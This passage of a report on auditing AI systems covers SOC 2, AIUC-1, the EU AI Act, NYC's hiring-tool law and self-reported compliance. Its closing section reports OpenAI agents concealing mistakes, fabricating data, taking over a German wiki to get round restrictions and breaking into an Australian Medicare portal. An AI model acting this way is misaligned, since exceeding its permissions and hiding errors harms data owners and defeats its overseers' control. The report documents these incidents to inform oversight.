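The applicants in this test must be fictional, so that no real person loses a loan. A manager outside the loan team has to know about the test to stop the letters and keep the cases out of credit records. The auditor should spread the files over several months, because sixty strange applications in one week would reveal the test.

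### What the main certificates examine

Few customers or business partners can run such tests, so they usually rely on a certificate or an accountant's report. The main schemes differ in what they cover.

| Scheme | What the auditor examines | Who sets the scope | Tests of behaviour against the deployer's own policy | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | The design of controls on one date | The audited company | None | The controls were suitably designed on that date |
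| SOC 2 Type 2 | The design and operation of controls over a period, often six to twelve months | The audited company | Only indirectly, if the company lists a control for the rule | The listed controls worked during the period, apart from any reported exceptions |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's system for managing AI | The certified organisation | Not required | The organisation manages its AI in the way the standard requires |
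| AIUC-1 | Controls and technical tests of a particular AI agent | The company that seeks the certificate | Only for risks that the company has listed | The agent met the scheme's criteria in the configuration examined |

A SOC 2 report is strictly an accountant's report, not a certificate. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the criteria for these reports. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, describes the criteria as a framework for independent accountants to assess controls over information systems. Every report covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The AICPA is revising the criteria. Comments are due by 15 January 2027, according to O'Bannon (2026), in *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*.

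SOC 2 reports cover companies that provide services to other organisations, so the bank will more often receive one from its software supplier than commission its own. The report may list controls that the supplier expects its customers to run themselves, such as the review of loan refusals. So the supplier could have a Type 2 report with no exceptions even if nobody had examined the bank's loan officers.

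If a Type 2 report covers R5, the reader should check its list of tests. A test described as "inspected 25 refusals for evidence of approval" would have found nothing wrong at an insurer whose doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each case.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal checks through which an organisation manages AI. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that certification applies to this management system. An auditor may read R5's records to see whether the bank follows its own procedures, but doesn't have to send the assistant any messages. The bank could still hold the certificate if the assistant failed 10% of hardship customers, provided the bank had measured the failures and was working on them.

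A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, applies to the bodies that issue these certificates. According to iTeh's *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), it adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certification bodies and aims to make their work competent and consistent. This should reduce the number of auditors who don't understand AI, but even a competent auditor examines the management system rather than how often the AI violates policy.

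### AIUC-1 and the bank's five rules

AIUC-1 comes closer to testing the assistant itself. It is a private standard for AI agents, written by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for them. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, states that outside auditors accredited by AIUC assess the controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. The certificate is valid for 12 months, provided that technical tests are run at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*.

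The following table compares the bank's rules with the January 2026 controls in LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*.

| Rule | Closest control in AIUC-1 | Third-party tests at least every three months |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Tell users that they are dealing with an AI | None specific to this control |
| R2 | Prevent high-risk advice and answers outside the system's purpose | Yes |
| R3 | Prevent tool calls that access restricted information | Yes |
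| R4 | Prevent other high-risk outputs that the organisation has defined | Only if the bank lists missed transfers |
| R5 | Flag high-risk outputs for human review | None specific to this control |

The control for risks that the organisation defines could lead to regular tests of a written policy. If the bank lists "the assistant handles a hardship case itself" as a risk, third parties have to test for it at least every three months. Otherwise, the tests may never include a customer in financial trouble. Even for R2, a general test of high-risk advice may not use the bank's definition of personal investment advice.

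R5 is the weakest point. AIUC's July account lists detecting and reviewing high-risk outputs as optional, and human approval of sensitive tool actions as supplemental. A company can therefore get the certificate without anyone testing whether its staff review the assistant's decisions.

The certificate may also cover a different agent from the one the customer uses. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data flows to include. Zeltser advises buyers to compare these with what they will use, and to ask for the latest quarterly test results.

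AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that certificates held by a provider don't show that a financial institution has properly configured and controlled a particular use. This caution is more credible because AIUC has a commercial interest in certification.

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC launched a joint offering, which *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes as combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assurance for AI agents. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two organisations present it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The combination makes sense because SOC 2 covers a company's general controls and AIUC-1 adds tests of the agent. But a buyer who cares about R5 should still check the scope, since neither scheme on its own requires a test of the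 loan officers.

An *agreed-upon procedures* engagement, which is less well known, would suit the bank's policy better. An accountant carries out specified checks and reports the findings without an overall opinion. Sensiba is an accounting firm that offers such reports for AI systems, and its *AI Accuracy* argues that ordinary SOC reports were not designed to validate an AI's accuracy. For R4, the bank could specify "draw 299 hardship conversations at random and count those without a transfer". For R5, it could specify the test with 60 wrong refusals, and the reader would then have to decide whether catching 24 of them is good enough. But the bank could also specify five easy checks, so readers need to see the procedures as well as the results.

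### The allegations against Delve

These documents are useful only if the auditor did the work. In March 2026, anonymous writers calling themselves DeepDelver accused Delve, a start-up that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and other certifications, of faking much of that work. According to The American Bazaar, they alleged that Delve gave customers "fabricated evidence of board meetings, tests, and processes that never happened". They also alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions for audit firms that approved reports without proper checks.

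Inc. reported that Delve disputed the claims and attributed the similarity between its customers' reports to standard industry templates. Templates could explain why two companies' reports describe the same controls in the same words, but not why there are records of a meeting that DeepDelver says never took place.

IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may themselves face liability. The bank can reduce this risk by asking its supplier for the evidence behind a few of the tests in an audit report. For example, if the auditor inspected 25 access approvals, the supplier should be able to produce one and name the person who gave it.

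### How US insurance supervisors examine AI programmes

Supervisors depend less on certificates because they can demand records. In the United States, the states supervise insurers and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin that calls for insurers to have a written programme for their use of AI, and about half of the states have since issued it. Supervisors can ask for the programme and for evidence that the insurer follows it.

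Twelve states began to pilot a common set of questions in March 2026. Foley's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* lists its four parts:

- Exhibit A measures how much the insurer uses AI.
- Exhibit B covers governance, which the insurer can describe in a narrative or a checklist.
- Exhibit C asks for details of high-risk systems.
- Exhibit D asks about the data that the models use.

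Exhibit B mainly provides evidence of how an insurer's controls are designed. If an insurer writes that a doctor reviews every denial its software recommends, the supervisor learns that the rule exists but not whether the doctor opens the files. Iowa's insurance commissioner, Doug Ommen, described a similarly modest aim of understanding what companies do and "what controls are in place", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams*.

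Some supervisors could go further, because the pilot states also use the tool in market conduct examinations (NAIC, 2026). In these examinations, supervisors check how an insurer treats its customers and can sample its claim files. The NAIC's handbook has traditionally used a benchmark of 7% for errors in claims and 10% for most other errors. Examiners could select denials that the written programme requires a person to review, then check the reviewers' times and decisions as the bank's auditor would.

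*NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* (Hilton, 2025) reports that each state can choose whether to join the pilot and that industry trade groups have heavily criticised the tool. Coverager's *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook* gives a schedule in which company surveys run until 30 September 2026 and a revised version of the tool is open for comment that month. The NAIC does not appear to have published any results from the pilot, so it is unclear whether the tool has helped supervisors catch an insurer breaking its own written programme.

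## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

American insurance supervisors mostly examine AI that companies already use. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, also requires a check before certain systems go on the market or into use. It calls these systems *high-risk* because they can seriously affect people's safety or rights. The Act calls the check a *conformity assessment* and defines it as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system meets a list of legal requirements. Providers assess most of these systems themselves, including those that assess loan applicants.

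The high-risk requirements don't apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as software that scores loan applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices and lifts. When the European Commission proposed the Omnibus, it cited missing standards and delays in naming national authorities and assessment bodies. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57 in favour, with 174 abstentions.

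### The assistant's two jobs

Suppose the bank operates in the EU. Its assistant answers customers and recommends loan decisions, and the Act treats these two jobs very differently.

For an assistant that answers customers, the main duty is to disclose that it is an AI. This duty, in Article 50, has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The provider must design the assistant so that people learn they are dealing with an AI by the start of the conversation, unless that would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. R1 is stricter because it has no exception for obvious cases. Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to do so.

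Recommending loan decisions is high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists evaluating individuals' creditworthiness as a high-risk use, except to detect fraud. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. The bank might argue that its assistant only prepares a loan officer's decision.

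That argument would probably fail. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows that the exemption never covers systems that profile people. EU data-protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics, such as their economic situation. An assistant that recommends refusing an applicant because of their income and debts does this. However, the provider initially decides whether an exemption applies. It must write down its reasoning and register the system, but nobody has to approve the decision before launch.

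The bank can also limit what it has to assess. If one system both chats with customers and scores applicants, the high-risk rules may apply to all of it. The bank could instead use separate scoring software and have the chatbot only collect forms and deliver results. The chatbot that handles customers in financial hardship would then probably need no conformity assessment.

### When the bank becomes a provider

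The provider carries out the conformity assessment and has most of the other legal duties. A deployer mainly has to use the system as instructed and supervise it. Whether the bank is a provider or a deployer depends on what it does with the software.

| What the bank does | Its role for the loan system |
|---|---|
| Uses a software firm's loan system as the firm's instructions describe | Deployer |
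| Builds a loan system on a developer's model, or has one built, and runs it under the bank's name | Provider |
| Puts its own name on a loan system that a firm already sells | Provider, though a contract can allocate the duties differently |
| Makes a substantial modification to a loan system it bought | Provider |
| Makes a customer-service chatbot recommend loan decisions | Provider |

The first two roles follow from the Act's definitions, and the last three from Article 25. The bank could easily take on the last one by accident, for example if an engineer added "assess whether the applicant can repay" to the chatbot's system prompt. The bank would then be the provider of a high-risk system, even though it had not trained a model or bought new software.

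The bank would then need information from the chatbot's original provider. The Omnibus specifies that this includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Cautious vendors will probably say this in their standard terms. Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models and tools, so the bank should negotiate access before it changes the prompt.

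### Internal control and notified bodies

Article 43 sets out two procedures. In the first, *internal control* under Annex VI, the provider takes three steps:

1. It verifies that its *quality management system*, the procedures by which it designs, tests and monitors its AI, meets Article 17.
2. It examines the technical documentation to decide whether the AI system meets the legal requirements.
3. It verifies that the development process and the plan for monitoring the system after launch match the documentation.

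The other procedure, in Annex VII, involves a *notified body*, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess AI systems. The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. It has full access to the training and testing data and can ask for more evidence. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the notified body, it must run its own. As a last resort, it can request access to the trained model. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate and audits the quality management system periodically.

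| System | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Creditworthiness, hiring, exams and most other uses in Annex III | Internal control |
| Biometrics, such as face recognition, if the provider has fully applied the official standards | Internal control or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics, if the standards are missing or the provider has applied only some of them | Notified body |
| AI in products such as medical devices and toys | The procedure in that product's own safety law, which may involve a notified body |

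The bank's loan system therefore goes through internal control, and the Omnibus did not change this. The bank could hire an outside auditor voluntarily, but the auditor's report would not be an Annex VII certificate.

Under either procedure, the assessment covers the same requirements.

| Requirement | What it means for the loan system |
|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identify foreseeable harms, such as wrongful refusals, and reduce them |
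| Data (Article 10) | Use suitable data and check it for bias |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Describe how the system works and how the provider tested it |
| Logging (Article 12) | Record relevant events automatically |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Tell deployers how accurate the system is, where it fails and how to supervise it |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Let a person understand, ignore or reverse a recommendation |
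| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Perform consistently and withstand faults and attacks |

Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before launch against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". These thresholds resemble the tolerance an auditor should set before looking at any results. But the Act doesn't specify numbers, so one provider could accept wrongful refusals for 1% of applicants and another for 5%, and each would judge whether its own threshold was appropriate.

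If a bank is the provider and complies with EU financial-services rules on internal governance, the Act also treats it as meeting most of Article 17's quality management requirements. The bank's conformity assessment may therefore rely heavily on procedures that it wrote for other purposes.

According to *EU AI Act conformity assessment*, a provider that passes its own assessment must still sign a declaration of conformity, attach the CE marking and register the system in an EU database before launch. It must keep the declaration for ten years. For credit systems, the public part of the database will include the declaration and the provider's instructions for use, but not the technical documentation behind the assessment.

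### Harmonised standards in late 2026

The Act's requirements are broad. Article 14, for example, doesn't state how much time a loan officer needs to review a refusal. *Harmonised standards*, which the European Commission asks the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write, are supposed to supply such details. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission checks each standard against the Act and, if satisfied, submits a reference to it for the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then has a *presumption of conformity*, which means that authorities presume it meets the requirements the standard covers unless evidence shows otherwise.

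The first of these standards, EN 18286 on quality management, appeared in July 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It took legal effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). The risk management standard is still a draft, which went out for comment in May 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). The cybersecurity draft went out for comment the same month, and the standard is due to be published on 12 January 2027 (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN 18282*).

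EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity only for the quality management system. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it covers how an organisation manages AI.

Because the standards are missing, a provider of face-recognition software can't choose internal control. The bank has to use internal control in any case, so it must interpret the requirements itself. An outsider challenging the bank's interpretation has no official benchmark to cite.

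To save time, the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC have shortened their procedure. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft that passes the comment stage can skip the formal vote, and the comments are left for the next version. A provider could therefore get a presumption of conformity from a text despite sound objections that experts had already raised. CEN and CENELEC describe the measure as exceptional and temporary.

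In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called for more transparency in how these standards are made (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Consumer groups have some influence on the standards. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standard-setting, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and pushed for clear requirements, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

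### Changes to the system, and systems already in use

An assessment under internal control has no expiry date, but the provider must repeat it after a *substantial modification*. This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the legal requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

Changing an interest rate in the bank's documents would not count as a substantial modification. Replacing the model that evaluates applicants probably would, unless the original assessment provided for it. The bank could write, for example, that it will switch to the developer's newer models if they pass a specified set of tests. This is reasonable if the tests are good, but a vaguely worded plan could cover almost any change.

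The definition also doesn't cover some changes that matter for the written policy. If an engineer deletes R4 from the chatbot's prompt, the auditor's result for R4 is no longer valid. But the Act doesn't require a transfer to a person, so the deletion wouldn't by itself trigger a new conformity assessment.

If a system is placed on the market or put into service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply only after a significant change to its design. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) calls this a "substantial modification", and the original Act's preamble treats the two terms as equivalent in substance. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, but private banks have no such deadline.

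Under the Omnibus, one early sale exempts later units of the same type and model as long as the design stays the same. A software firm could sell its loan system to one bank in November 2027 and to a hundred more in 2028 without a conformity assessment. But such exemptions may not last long, because AI developers regularly retire old models. Firms that rent a model will then have to replace it, and the replacement may count as a significant change.

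### Whether a pass shows that the assistant follows its policy

A conformity assessment uses the provider's documentation to check whether a system meets the Act's requirements. It doesn't check whether the system follows the deployer's own rules. A bank that tells customers its assistant has passed the assessment has therefore not shown that the assistant follows the bank's written policy.

| Rule | Closest duty in the Act | What a pass shows about the rule |
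|---|---|---|
| R1 | Disclosure of AI (Article 50) | Nothing, because Article 50 is not among the requirements assessed |
| R2 | None | Nothing |
| R3 | Cybersecurity (Article 15) | Perhaps that the loan system resists attacks, but not that the assistant verifies each customer |
| R4 | None | Nothing |
| R5 | Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | That an officer is able to reverse a refusal, but not that one reviews every refusal |

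The Act and the policy overlap in a few places. The most useful is the instructions for use, which Article 26 requires deployers to follow. If the software firm's instructions require a trained person to compare every recommended refusal with the applicant's documents, an officer who approves 300 refusals without opening them puts the bank in breach of both R5 and the Act. If the instructions require checking only one refusal in ten, the bank could follow them and still break R5. A bank that is also the provider writes the instructions and can decide whether to include R5.

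Human oversight is the second overlap. Article 14 requires the system's design to help officers understand its limits and resist the tendency to trust automated advice. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the bank gives one half-time officer 1,000 refusals a month to review, it may violate Article 26 even if the design satisfies Article 14. The test with 60 planted wrong refusals would provide evidence about compliance with both Article 26 and R5. A conformity assessment can't provide this evidence because it takes place before the officers start work.

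Article 27 also requires deployers of credit systems to assess the systems' effects on people's fundamental rights, describe how human oversight will work, and notify the authority of the results. A supervisor could therefore compare the bank's description of its reviews with the loan officers' records. Under Article 86, someone who is refused a loan can ask the bank to explain the system's role in the decision. An explanation that mentions no human reviewer would be a reason to investigate R5.

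The third overlap is in the logs that Article 12 requires. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise, and banks must keep them with their other financial-services records. That is much longer than the 30 days in the earlier example, but an auditor who comes once a year could still find half the year's logs missing. The duty also covers only the high-risk system, so if the chatbot is separate, the bank could still delete conversations about hardship after 30 days.

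### Checks after launch

Article 72 requires the provider to carry out *post-market monitoring*, which means collecting and analysing data on how the system performs after launch, following a written plan. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for stand-alone systems start to apply. Providers must also report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. These include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a discriminatory pattern of loan refusals could qualify.

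National *market surveillance authorities* enforce the Act. For a bank's loan system, the authority is normally the country's financial supervisor. The Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office sole authority over many systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, but it left banks' credit systems with the financial supervisors.

Under Article 74, authorities can demand full access to the provider's documentation and to its training and testing data, as far as their task requires. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess conformity and have first tried testing and auditing with the other material. This restriction may matter little for a language-model assistant, since authorities can probably learn less about how it treats customers from the code than from the prompt and the logs. They can request the logs under Article 21.

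Authorities can also test in secret. Article 14 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on checking products, lets them acquire samples under a cover identity, inspect them and reverse-engineer them. The AI Act applies this law to AI systems and lets authorities use the power remotely. An authority could, for example, subscribe to a hiring system in the name of an invented company. The vendor would not know which customer was the authority, so it could not give the authority a better version, as Volkswagen did by making its cars run cleaner during emissions tests.

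The power to acquire samples is harder to apply to the bank. If the bank built its loan system for its own use, a supervisor couldn't buy it and would have to pose as a customer, perhaps submitting fictitious loan applications, which private testers largely can't do. The law was written with physical goods in mind, so it is unclear whether a conversation counts as acquiring a sample. The supervisor may have other powers under banking law and can always ask for the logs.

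Even a successful secret test would measure only compliance with the Act. The supervisor could act on a breach of R2 only if another law, such as the rules on investment advice, covered the same conduct.

Consumer groups and researchers have none of these powers, but Article 85 lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority. Under the amended Article 77, public bodies that enforce laws against discrimination can obtain a system's documentation through that authority when they need it for their work. A consumer group that finds suspicious refusals in a mystery-shopper test could therefore take its evidence to the financial supervisor or the national equality body.

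### The arguments for and against self-assessment

According to the original Act's preamble, professional certifiers had experience mainly in product safety, so the EU limited their role for other AI systems, at least at first, in favor of self-assessment. Requiring notified bodies to assess credit, hiring and education systems could also create a backlog. In 2023 the EU postponed deadlines in its new medical device rules, largely because notified bodies could not process all the applications in time.

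Self-assessment is also faster, and the provider knows the system best because it has the data, the test results and the engineers who can explain them. A notified body would need time to learn what the bank's staff already know, and a bank might postpone a useful fix if the change required outside approval. Fines give providers a reason to be careful, since breaching the main duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

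A provider that assesses its own system has a strong incentive to pass it, since a failure delays the launch, and no outsider has to read the documentation before customers start using the system. Even an honest provider can overlook problems. If nobody at the bank knows that the assistant tells weak applicants to reapply later, the bank will leave this problem out of its risk analysis, tests and monitoring plan, and sincerely conclude that its system complies.

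A notified body might notice the problem, but is far from certain to. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, was auditing its quality system. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check the manufacturer's business records, unless there were signs that the devices might not comply. Annex VII of the AI Act gives notified bodies a clearer duty to test, but only when the provider's own tests don't satisfy them, so a notified body that is easily satisfied may never test the system.

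The case for self-assessment therefore depends on how often authorities check the results. If a supervisor examined a random 2% of credit systems each year, a given system would have a 90% chance of going unexamined for five years. At those odds, a large fine is a weak deterrent unless complaints lead the supervisor to the worst systems.

Article 43 lets the Commission extend the notified-body procedure to credit systems without new legislation, after considering how well internal control works and whether enough notified bodies exist. Supervisors could gather evidence on internal control by drawing a random sample of self-assessed systems and repeating the providers' tests. If they examined 60 credit systems in 2028 and found that 20 had wrongly passed self-assessment, the case for outside assessment would be strong. If they found none, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such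 systems had wrongly passed, and the expense of notified bodies would be much harder to justify.

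## What self-reported compliance can and cannot show

An outsider without the time or access to test a deployment has to rely on what the company says about it. The bank might publish a single sentence each year, such as "Our assistant transferred 99% of customers who mentioned financial hardship." (In the EU, most providers of high-risk systems will also assess themselves.) The argument for believing such a statement has four premises:

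1. The company knows its system best.
2. It looks for violations.
3. It reports what it finds.
4. The law punishes false statements.

A clean report is weak evidence if banks sometimes fail to look for a problem, find it, or report it. Suppose half of all banks fail many of their hardship customers. Of these failing banks, 60% look for the problem, 80% of those that look find it, and 50% of those that find it report it. Then 24% of failing banks report the problem. The other 76% publish a clean report, as does every good bank, so a clean report lowers the chance that a bank is failing only from 50% to 0.76 / (0.76 + 1) = 43%.

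### Whether companies know and look

The bank has the best evidence, including the traces, system prompt and loan officers' records. But a deployer may know little about the parts it buys. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), a study of hiring software in New York City, points out that most employers lease such software. Typically, neither the employer nor the auditor it hires has direct access to the vendor's system and training data.

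A company can also look for violations and miss them. The operator of the food-ordering assistant described earlier had an automatic quality check that passed a whole batch of conversations and missed every defect that human reviewers found. The operator could honestly have reported that the whole batch had passed.

Some companies have a reason not to test their AI systems. If an employer tests its hiring software and finds that it disadvantages women, rejected applicants could use the result in court. Wright and colleagues call the decision not to test "deliberate ignorance" and note that a discrimination case can cost far more than a fine for skipping the test.

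### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, leaves companies to decide for themselves whether they have anything to report. An employer that uses an automated tool to choose people for jobs or promotions must hire an independent auditor to test it for bias every year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Violations carry fines of $500 to $1,500 a day.

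The audits measure *impact ratios*. If a tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the impact ratio for women is 35/50 = 0.7. A ratio below 0.8 often counts as a warning sign in American discrimination cases, but Local Law 144 only requires employers to publish the ratio, however low it is.

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audit reports and notices to candidates from 391 employers, searching as a job seeker would and spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

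The roughly 95% of employers without a report did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a human decision, so two employers can use identical software and have different duties. Each employer decides whether its own use meets any of these conditions, and the law has no formal procedure for challenging that decision. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes that employers whose managers play the main part in decisions can properly say that the law doesn't cover them.

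Other innocent explanations are that an employer doesn't use such a tool or emails its notices to candidates. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers avoided the tools because of the law. Others may have broken the law by ignoring it or by hiding an unfavourable audit. Wright and colleagues call this situation, in which an outsider can't tell a violation from a case the law doesn't cover, "null compliance". They wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

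The compliance rate is the number of employers that published an audit divided by the number that had to. It was 100% if the law covered only the 18 employers that published one, and 5% if it covered all 391. The students' search can't narrow that range. The bank could create the same problem by rewording R4 to cover "customers whom the bank considers to be in hardship". An assistant that transferred nobody might then be breaking the rule constantly or not at all, depending on whom the bank considered to be in hardship.

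The audits that employers published looked good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But people who work in the audit industry said in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several audit firms said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report with two ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. This is what one would expect to see if employers hid bad results, but it isn't proof, since that employer may have stopped using the tool.

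Even a published ratio can hide disparities within individual jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises official guidance that appears to let auditors merge data from different jobs and employers. Suppose a tool passes 50% of men and 30% of women for one job, and 30% of men and 50% of women for another. If 100 men and 100 women apply for each job, the combined ratio is 1.0, although the ratio within each job is 0.6 for whichever group is disadvantaged.

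Public audit reports remained rare after the first few months. Gerchick et al. (2025) found only 44 by November 2024, covering about 2% of the 500 largest American companies.

### What state auditors found in the same companies

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work up to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one violation. The state auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

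The 17 cases were not confirmed violations, and one company may have accounted for several. Still, the gap is large, and the state auditors blamed it partly on the department's failure to use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit. The comparison shows that published audits can be defective, but it doesn't cover the much larger number of employers that published none.

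The department had relied mainly on complaints. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the City Council that the department had not received many, was not an expert in AI, and had received no new resources for the law. But when state auditors phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer instead. The low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

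Timko and Schmidt report that the department saw no evidence of widespread violations. It fully accepted 10 of the auditors' 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of published audits. But it declined to look for violations beyond complaints, to study why complaints were so rare, or to investigate all 17 potential violations.

Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has since become the department's commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. In October 2026, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. It is unclear whether this has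 led to any fines under Local Law 144.

The city also relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, a practice that state auditors questioned in 2026. City & State (2026) quotes the city's reply that its latest annual list contained a record number of tools, but that doesn't show how many tools are missing from the list.

### Scoring companies on their own commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the US government in 2023, giving points for publicly disclosed behaviour. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. On protecting *model weights*, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

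A company that scores zero here may have excellent security but not describe it, partly to avoid helping thieves. As with the hiring law, the researchers could confirm that some companies had kept a commitment but usually couldn't confirm that others had broken it. A company could also raise its score by publishing more about what it already does. The scores are therefore better evidence of what companies disclose than of what they do.

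### OpenAI's reports on its own agents

A company that admits misconduct is more believable than one that reports none, because it has little reason to invent an embarrassing incident. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour by its models, the first under a new disclosure framework. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, the incidents occurred in training or testing and included attempts to conceal mistakes, fabricate data and act without permission. A month later, Forlini (2026) reported four more in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. OpenAI rated two of these critical, but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

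These reports show that the incidents happened, but not how often such incidents occur. The number reported depends on how hard OpenAI looks and what it decides to count, so a rival that has published no reports may have safer agents or may not have looked for incidents.

Two earlier incidents show how much the classification matters. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that OpenAI treated this as a security incident and disclosed it the following day. Other OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki and used it to store information and coordinate their work. OpenAI classified that as model misalignment, meaning the agents acted against their developer's intentions, and did not disclose it. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after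 the news agency Reuters revealed it, and that some employees had known about it for weeks. OpenAI then said that its disclosure practices for misalignment needed to expand, and published the new framework soon after.

The breach of an Australian government website shows where delays can arise even when a company does report. An internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released to parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

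| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff notice the email | 84 |
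| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office | 92 |

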